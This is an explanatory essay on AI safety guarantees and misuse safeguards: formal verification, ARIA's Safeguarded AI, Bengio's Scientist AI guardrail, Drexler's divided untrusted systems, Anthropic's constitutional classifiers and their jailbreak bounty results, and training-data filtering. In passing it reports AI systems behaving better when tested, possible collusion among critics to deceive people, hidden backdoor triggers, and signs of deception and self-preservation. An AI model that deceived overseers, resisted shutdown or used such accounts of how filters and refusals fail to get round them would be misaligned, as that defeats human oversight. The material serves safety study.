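People can also disagree about whether a correctly proved statement amounts to the announced result. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. After the Lean code came out, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the proof established only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. A kernel cannot settle such a dispute, because the disagreement is about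 what the announcement should have meant.

The person who relies on the program should therefore write the specification, or at least read it closely, rather than leave it to the AI system that has to meet it. A proof protects against coding errors but not against a flawed specification, and Leveson found that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. A specification about effects in the physical world is even harder to write because it also needs a mathematical model of that world.

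### The undecidability objection

Some computer scientists argue that no program can reliably tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Their argument runs as follows:

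1. Suppose a perfect checker existed that could determine, for any program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program and write a new one that first runs it and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original one finishes. The perfect checker could therefore determine whether any harmless program ever finishes.
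4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

They concluded that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system, because it could run any program at all.

The theorem is correct, but a lock does not have to judge every program. It can accept the programs that come with a valid proof of safety and reject all the others, whether they are unsafe or just unproved. It would reject the program in step 2 unless the program's author could prove that the first part never finishes. The verifier only has to check a proof that someone else has found, and it can reject any proof that takes too long to check. During Sutherland's checks, one kernel reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once the limit was raised. A strict lock would have wrongly rejected those five at first,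 but it would not have accepted anything false.

The lock will reject some safe programs, however hard programmers work to prove them safe. If every safe program had a proof, a computer could simulate any program step by step while also searching through all possible proofs. It would eventually find either the harm or the proof, and so could determine whether any given program was safe, which the theorem rules out. In practice, a more common problem is that a safe program has a proof that nobody has found.

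Checking large proofs also takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the current way of checking proofs with additional kernels will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people now propose.

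Requiring a machine-checked proof also works only where people can state precisely what they want. Many useful requests to an AI system, such as asking for a sympathetic letter or sound career advice, have no specification that a verifier could check the output against. If every output needed a proof, the system could not fulfill any of these requests.

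## Designing the whole system around a safety guarantee

A correct program can still do harm if its specification leaves out something about the world. Software that balances a power grid, for instance, may meet its specification and still cause a blackout because the specification does not describe how the grid behaves in a storm. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for extending mathematical guarantees from programs to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term to cover several lines of research that share a basic design.

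### World model, specification and verifier

The design adds three parts to an AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system would meet the specification if the world behaved as the model describes. Shields for learned controllers already work this way in small settings such as a water tank. Guaranteed safe AI would apply the design to systems as general as household robots and medical advisers.

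The paper's Definition 3.1 requires the three parts to produce a quantitative safety guarantee, and it sets three conditions:

- The specification reflects how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
- The verifier provides a proof, a limit on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of including too many possible outcomes.

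These guarantees vary greatly in strength. The strongest is a proof that the system never breaks the specification, whatever its input. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability that the system will break it. The weakest that the definition accepts is an estimate of that limit, from a method that would reach the correct answer if it could run forever. Because the method has to stop, the estimate people use may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues call a guarantee strong only if people can at least calculate how much the verifier has left unchecked.

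They also rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide. The table gives some examples.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' impressions | Hand-written rules against a few specific harms | A complete statement of everything people want |
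| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | An automated search that would eventually try every input | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

### A self-driving car at a crossing

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Here is a small piece of that problem, with invented numbers.

The specification is a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. One rule might be that the car must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian each time it meets one at a crossing.

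The world model covers the car's brakes, the road layout, the weather and the people nearby. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the model includes everything they might do, such as approaching the crossing at any speed up to 3 metres per second. It doesn't assign probabilities to these actions, and the verifier has to check them all. The model uses probabilities where engineers have measurements. For example, they might have measured that the car's camera and laser scanner each fail to detect a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 crossings.

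The verifier then proves that the car stops in time if at least one sensor notices the pedestrian, whatever the pedestrian does within the model. A collision therefore happens only if both sensors fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the car meets the rule.

Fog can make both sensors fail at once. Suppose 1 percent of crossings are foggy, and both sensors miss the pedestrian in 1 percent of those. Both then fail in one crossing in 10,000, 100 times the limit, even though each sensor may still fail no more than once in 1,000. The proof is valid, but its model includes the false assumption that the failures are independent.

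For such cases, the paper's design includes monitors that check the model's assumptions while the car drives. If an assumption fails, a backup controller takes over, using a shorter rulebook and a model that assumes less about the surroundings.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

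(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million guarantees at least a 99.9 percent chance of staying safe, while an ε of one in a thousand guarantees only 37 percent. No proof can establish ε itself, so engineers have to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

### Why tests are not enough

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that evaluators studied ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a fault that appears only in response to a secret trigger, and cryptography can make such a fault extremely hard for testers to find. A system might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

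Testing for rare harms takes a huge number of trials. The paper suggests that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without one. For 95 percent confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to self-driving cars.

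Splitting the problem into parts reduces the number of trials. Engineers would need about three million crossings without a collision to show by testing alone that the car in the example meets its rule. They need only about 3,000 crossings without a miss to show that a sensor fails less than once in 1,000 crossings. The proof gets from that result to the rule for the whole car, but only if the failures are independent, which 3,000 crossings are far too few to confirm. Whole-system guarantees therefore still depend on tests, and people have to examine most closely the assumptions that the tests did not cover.

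Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but a bridge has fewer unexpected ways to fail than an AI system that deals with people, some of whom may be trying to make it fail.

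### Hardware that refuses to run

A guarantee is of little use if anyone can run a version of the system without it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) therefore proposes building the checks into machines. Its "provable contract" is secure hardware that lets a device act only if the action meets a formal specification. Without a proof of safety, a drone would not take off, a laboratory machine would not make DNA, and a computer chip would not run a program. Other contracts would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

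For the DNA machine, someone would still have to specify which sequences are dangerous. The simplest hardware locks avoid this difficulty because they check only a date, a place or a permission. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest programs that expire, chips that work only in approved locations, and chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens. If the tokens expire quickly, the issuer can stop every system that depends on them by issuing no more. Like a railway air brake, this lock engages when its supply is cut off. It could also stop useful systems if the issuer's computers failed.

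*How to not build AGI*, part of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two more such locks. A chip could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a computing cluster. It could also produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and amount of computing used to train a model. Much of the technology exists, since many phones already block unapproved operating systems. Aguirre acknowledges that the limits would apply to more and more ordinary computers as chips improved, that better algorithms might make them ineffective, and that people would object on privacy grounds. A licence also shows only that somebody approved the system, and that person may have misjudged it.

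An attacker with physical access could try to alter the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already compromised some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose adding sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys, although an attacker could then disable a machine by setting off its sensors.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is probably the only way to control a superintelligent system. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, and on the fact that a computer has a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable and hostile system may well find it.

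The reasoning is sound for a computer that the axioms describe completely, since one could in principle check every state. But a proof may be too long for anyone to find, so not having one does not show that a violation is possible. When the property concerns people or the physical world, a proof may be missing only because the axioms are incomplete. Even with a proof, an opponent can look for places where the world differs from the axioms. The argument gives good reason to prefer proofs where people can get them, but it does not show that every other safeguard is bound to fail.

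### The United Kingdom's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, began a programme in 2024 to try the idea in practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original plan. AI models would help experts write a world model and a specification, which people would then audit. Other AI models would search for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit. A further training process would produce a controller simple enough to verify. The resulting "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within the proven limits.

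The programme aimed to disprove three claims:

1. Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.
2. Even with such a specification, an AI system that provably satisfied it could not compete with ordinary ones.
3. Even if it could compete, nobody would use it.

Dalrymple planned at least one demonstration in a narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped to give countries a reason to restrict the most powerful AI to guaranteed systems. In a simplified model of international competition, they would have such a reason if this took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, not on observation.

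In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected the leading companies' models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million for that work to building tools. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

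The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, gives a second reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Data for power grids, water systems and air traffic control once travelled on dedicated wires but now travels over the internet, and AI is enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks.

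The tools include a common mathematical language for describing very different systems, a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof has been checked, and software that helps people review specifications. They must also work for neural networks, for which a direct proof is often infeasible. One approach is to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

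Suppose a neural network controls how fast a battery charges. The battery starts below 30 degrees and must never exceed 60. A certificate might consist of a line at 45 degrees, and the checker would confirm three facts:

1. Every possible starting temperature is below the line.
2. Every dangerous temperature is above it.
3. From any temperature at or below the line, the network's next decision keeps the battery at or below it.

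Together these facts show that the battery never overheats, however long it runs, if the model of how it heats up is right.

By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann describes the common language and the database as goals it has yet to reach. The cancelled part was also meant to provide the main test of the second claim, that provably safe systems cannot compete. ARIA's change of plan therefore leaves that claim largely untested and does not show that gatekeepers are impossible.

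### A predictor without goals

A gatekeeper that is an AI system could be untrustworthy, particularly if it has goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would predict and explain events without trying to bring them about. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to calculate how likely a statement is to be true.

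The system would consider several theories and weight each by its credibility. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the temperature of a reactor. One theory, with a credibility of 70 percent, implies a 1 percent chance of a leak. Another, with a credibility of 30 percent, implies a 20 percent chance. The overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.7 percent. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate 1 percent.

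To serve as a guardrail for the agent, Scientist AI would follow three steps:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule such as "do no harm".
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

If "harm" means only injury to people, the risk in the example might be 0.5 percent. If it also includes polluting a river, the risk is at least 6.7 percent. A guardrail with a 1 percent threshold would block the action because the broader interpretation is plausible. Nobody has to settle on one definition of harm in advance. But each additional interpretation can only raise the estimated risk, so a guardrail that considers many of them may block a lot of useful work.

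The threshold also has to reflect how many actions the agent takes. To keep the total risk over 10,000 actions below 1 percent, designers would need a threshold of about one in a million per action. Checking whether an AI system's one-in-a-million estimates are accurate would take millions of comparable cases, and hardly any exist for catastrophes.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect such a system to have no goals. Its training would reward accurate explanations of fixed data rather than results in the world, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast that sways an election, people could ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

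A theory with a hidden agenda would also need a longer description, and the method gives longer theories less weight. Each extra binary digit halves a theory's initial credibility, so ten extra digits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The theory would lose more credibility if the agenda made its predictions worse. This argument applies best to ideal calculations, which any real system will only approximate. Bengio and colleagues accept that the threat of hidden agendas needs more research, and they do not know whether the guardrail would be completely safe against a powerful agent that conceals its aims.

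Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. At its launch, LawZero warned that leading AI systems already showed signs of deception and self-preservation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, released in July 2026, gives a mathematical argument for the safety of a predictor that has no stake in the outcome. LawZero's immediate practical aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The mathematical argument concerns an ideal predictor, so experiments are needed to measure how many harmful actions the guardrail misses.

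In the less ambitious near-term version, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models, which learned by imitating people and may have picked up human-like goals. The full version would require training a new system from scratch, which is expensive, and the agents it has to judge will keep improving in the meantime. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is one reason LawZero has appointed a prominent board.

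### Dividing the work among untrusted systems

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that safety does not require any single trustworthy AI system. Large tasks could be divided much as they are in human organisations. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would look for flaws in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry out its steps, and separate systems would monitor their work.

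Drexler answers the usual objection, that the systems would work together to deceive people, by arguing that designers can make this very difficult. Deception is hard to coordinate among many systems that have different training and opposing objectives, can communicate only through a few channels, and do not remember earlier rounds. It is harder still if a single critic can expose it. Besides making deception harder, competing proposals and independent criticism tend to improve the answers.

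How well this works depends on how different the critics are. If each of five critics catches 70 percent of deceptive plans and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss one is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If they all share the same blind spots, the chance is 30 percent, the same as with one critic. Language models trained on much the same text could easily miss the same things without colluding. Drexler's design would reduce the need for trust, but someone would have to measure how often the critics fail together before they could quantify its safety.

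### Harms that nobody specified

Engineers already write safety specifications for narrow systems, such as that two robots never collide or that nobody can log in without a password. They can sometimes specify the safety of a whole system even when one of its parts has no precise specification. For a car, "do not hit anyone" is much easier to define than "recognise every pedestrian in a camera image".

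General advice is much harder to cover. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful depends on who reads it and on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may fail once a system optimises for it. For example, an AI manager told to minimise reported injuries might discourage staff from reporting them. Learning a specification from people's choices does not fully solve the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

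The most useful tasks may also be the hardest to specify. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (johnswentworth, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works, but other people could turn it into a weapon, and the user never thinks to ask about that. People want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, and those are the problems whose dangers they are least likely to foresee. Johnswentworth concludes that the system itself must check whether its output is safe, since users who have to catch every danger themselves will eventually miss one.

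Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this conclusion was too strong. Accident rates have probably fallen over the past few centuries as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to prevent them. People could keep doing part of the safety work for some time, with growing help from AI.

The thought experiment is a serious problem for hand-written specifications. A proof that the generator will not explode or leak radiation would be valid but miss the danger. Scientist AI might catch it, because it would estimate harm in general instead of checking a list, and one of the critics in Drexler's proposal might bring up weapons. But neither could provide a proof. The more kinds of harm a specification covers, the more it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as harm, and the weaker the available guarantee.

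### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects doubts that anything useful can be proved about a general AI system in the real world. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that any design with such a proof would need an impossible amount of computing power. He adds that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

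New physics is probably the smaller worry. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on details of human cells that nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone.

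They also offer two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can challenge them. The second is that if AI systems can predict the world well enough to carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first reply is convincing. The second is weaker, because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. An AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

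The world can also change after the verifier has finished. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that the assumptions behind current methods do not hold in open-ended settings. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that such agents keep measuring how reliable their models are and treat unfamiliar areas as uncertified. The robot would then avoid the shortcut until it had more evidence. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the complete system.

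### Cost and the effect of AI-written proofs

Companies have a reason to leave out a safeguard that makes a system much slower or more expensive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect systems with safety guarantees to become cheaper over time, because developers could reuse specifications and proof tools but have to repeat testing for each new model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect people to replace neural networks with verified programs that do the same job just as fast. They acknowledge that extracting a network's knowledge into such programs may require AI as capable as a person, which some researchers think would come too late.

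Bengio told Fortune that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". Systems with safety guarantees are therefore most likely to appeal first to organisations that already have to demonstrate safety, such as those that run power grids or design medical devices.

Progress in AI has removed one major objection by making proofs much easier to find. In 2023 sceptics could argue that automated proofs of large programs were decades away, and Tegmark and Omohundro replied that such proofs might arrive suddenly. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude. Claude has also written a proof that one of Lean's kernels is consistent.

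The other two parts of the design have not advanced in the same way. Ammann writes that, as proof search improves, trust comes to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit. AI can help with this too, for example by finding a case where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can decide which result they want. But a few people would still have to review the work of many more AI agents.

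Better proof-writing therefore helps most when a system has a short specification and interacts mostly with other computers. The designers of a firewall, for example, can state exactly which data it should let through. Better proof-writing helps much less with a system that designs new medicines. The system could prove that its calculations contain no errors, but its developers would still need clinical trials to find out whether the drug harms patients.

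## Filters and missing knowledge that keep a system from giving dangerous help

An AI system that can help design a medicine may also be able to help someone make a poison. A lock against misuse stops the system from giving dangerous help. It protects third parties, such as the people who might be poisoned, rather than the user. A pilot wants the ground-collision system to work, but someone who wants a weapon will look for a way past the lock and try again after each failure. Honest users sometimes have harmless requests blocked and get little direct benefit from the lock.

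The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Cyberattacks are the other main worry. In both biology and cybersecurity, the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

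### Three places for the lock

Designers can put a lock against misuse in three places:

- **The model's behaviour.** After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developers train it further to refuse dangerous requests.
- **The software around the model.** Separate programs called classifiers check the user's requests and the model's answers, and block those that look dangerous.
- **The model's knowledge.** Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

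A trained refusal is barely a lock, because it works only if the model detects the danger and behaves well. It also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. But refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, and developers keep improving them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

### How Anthropic built its classifiers

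The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company makes them:

1. **Write the rules.** People write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed list, the classifiers would block too many harmless questions.
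2. **Generate examples.** A language model that has no trained refusals writes questions on every item in both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then rewords and translates them. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions and simulated attempts to get past the filter.
3. **Train the classifiers.** One language model learns to recognise harmful requests and another learns to recognise harmful answers.
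4. **Set the thresholds.** The researchers choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false blocks on ordinary conversations below a fixed limit.
5. **Block during generation.** The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes. If the score passes the threshold, the software stops the answer there.

When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user has already seen everything before that point, so the classifier has to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. Suppose it stops any answer that scores above 0.8, and an answer starts with general chemistry, which scores 0.02. As the answer moves towards a forbidden procedure, the score rises to 0.3 and then to 0.85, and the classifier stops the answer before most of the procedure appears.

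A single high score is enough to end an answer, even if the scores before and after it are low. By the later stages of training, the researchers therefore judge the classifier by its highest score so far,

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

where pₜ is the score after token t. A brief false alarm in a harmless answer then counts as a full error, as it would for a real user.

### Two versions and their results

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task.

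None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got six answers in full detail across all attempts. One report seemed to show complete success, but only because a programming error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A filter's reliability therefore also depends on the software that blocks flagged text.

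The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's website. The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content, and covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

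In automated tests using kinds of attack that were absent from the classifiers' training, the second version blocked over 95 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for trained refusals alone. The researchers had chosen attempts designed to get past safeguards, so the second figure does not mean that the model answered 86 percent of all dangerous requests. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype but not the second version, so the second version's strength against determined attackers was less certain.

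### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the filter stronger and greatly reduced the computation it needs. They first had one classifier judge each answer together with the request that led to it, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. This change increased computation by half.

They then saved money by checking most traffic cheaply. The first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than a small separate classifier. It can afford to raise many false alarms, because an alarm only sends the conversation to the second classifier. That happened to about 5.5 percent of traffic. The software then combines the two scores:

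final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different errors. Two separate classifiers had more misses in common. The idea of running a check that needs little compute before one that needs more is older than language models. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Viola and Jones used it in 2001 to find objects in images quickly.

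The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
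| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. At that ratio, a filter that once added 24 percent to the cost of running a model would add less than 1 percent. The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in which the filter ran with blocking turned off.

The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. If the true rate had not changed from the previous generation, they would have found about four serious flaws on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. Testers in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

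### Safeguards on leading models in late 2026

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. In most applications, when a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The safe state is therefore a less capable answer, which is easier for an honest user to accept than no answer.

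Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A wider margin forces an attack to go further before it reaches anything dangerous, but it also blocks more harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the margin covered almost all of biology, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. It still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Better rules and training data let the classifier separate many more harmless requests from dangerous ones, which raising the threshold alone could not have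 done.

In early testing, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. The fall in blocks alone doesn't show this, since a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

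OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and also uses classifiers, some of which analyze the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI also looks for misuse that has already happened and acts against the people responsible. Anthropic normally keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for a similar purpose.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

All these filters run on the company's own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. A user who has the weights can run the model without the filters. They can also train it further, which usually undoes trained refusals within a few hundred steps. The developer cannot recall the copies. If the model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals will not give the user that material, although someone could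 still try to teach it to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on data from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They filtered the data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of technical words. About 92 percent of the documents had too few of these terms to need another look and went straight into the training data.
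2. A small classifier examined the rest and removed those that seemed to be about the dangerous subjects, while keeping ordinary biology.

This took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the first stage flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. On the original test, choosing the longest answer was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second format, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

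The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Ordinary retraining on unrelated text, which companies do to adapt models to their own needs, did not restore the knowledge either. But the models were small and the questions tested only factual knowledge, so the experiment does not measure how much a large model could help with a real weapon.

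This safeguard weakens when a model can get the missing information from outside its training data. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues gave the models, for each question, a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models then did well, because they could still read and reason about biology. A model connected to a search engine could find some of the missing material. It might add little to what the user could find alone, but it could still explain or combine the results.

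A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, made it harder for the models to use such passages. None of the defences withstood every combination of attacks. But a model's ability to use supplied information could help a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for researchers it has vetted.

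### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about hacking from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed it from the texts for a later stage of training and from the tasks on which the model practised by trial and error, but kept general programming.

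The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the removal. The model still outperformed its predecessor on hacking, so the public received a more capable tool than before.

Hacking ability is probably harder to remove than knowledge of biological weapons because it draws on skills that developers want to keep. A model that can find and fix errors in a program has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. It is less likely to be able to work out a detailed fact about a pathogen from general knowledge. Moonshot also had a modest stated aim, which was to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of the best existing models. It noted that open models help organisations secure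 their own software.

### Why no filter can catch everything

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to prove that filters have a limit. Take any large and varied supply of harmless requests. Their main theorem states that there is a language model, and a supply of harmful requests to it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two supplies apart. The filter has to let most harmless requests through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. The result has four main assumptions:

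- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need supervision.
- The filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings while it is in use.
- The model is one that the researchers designed for the proof.

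The proof relies on the model having more computing time than the filter, which lets the model work out things the filter cannot. A second theorem covers filters on answers and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers.

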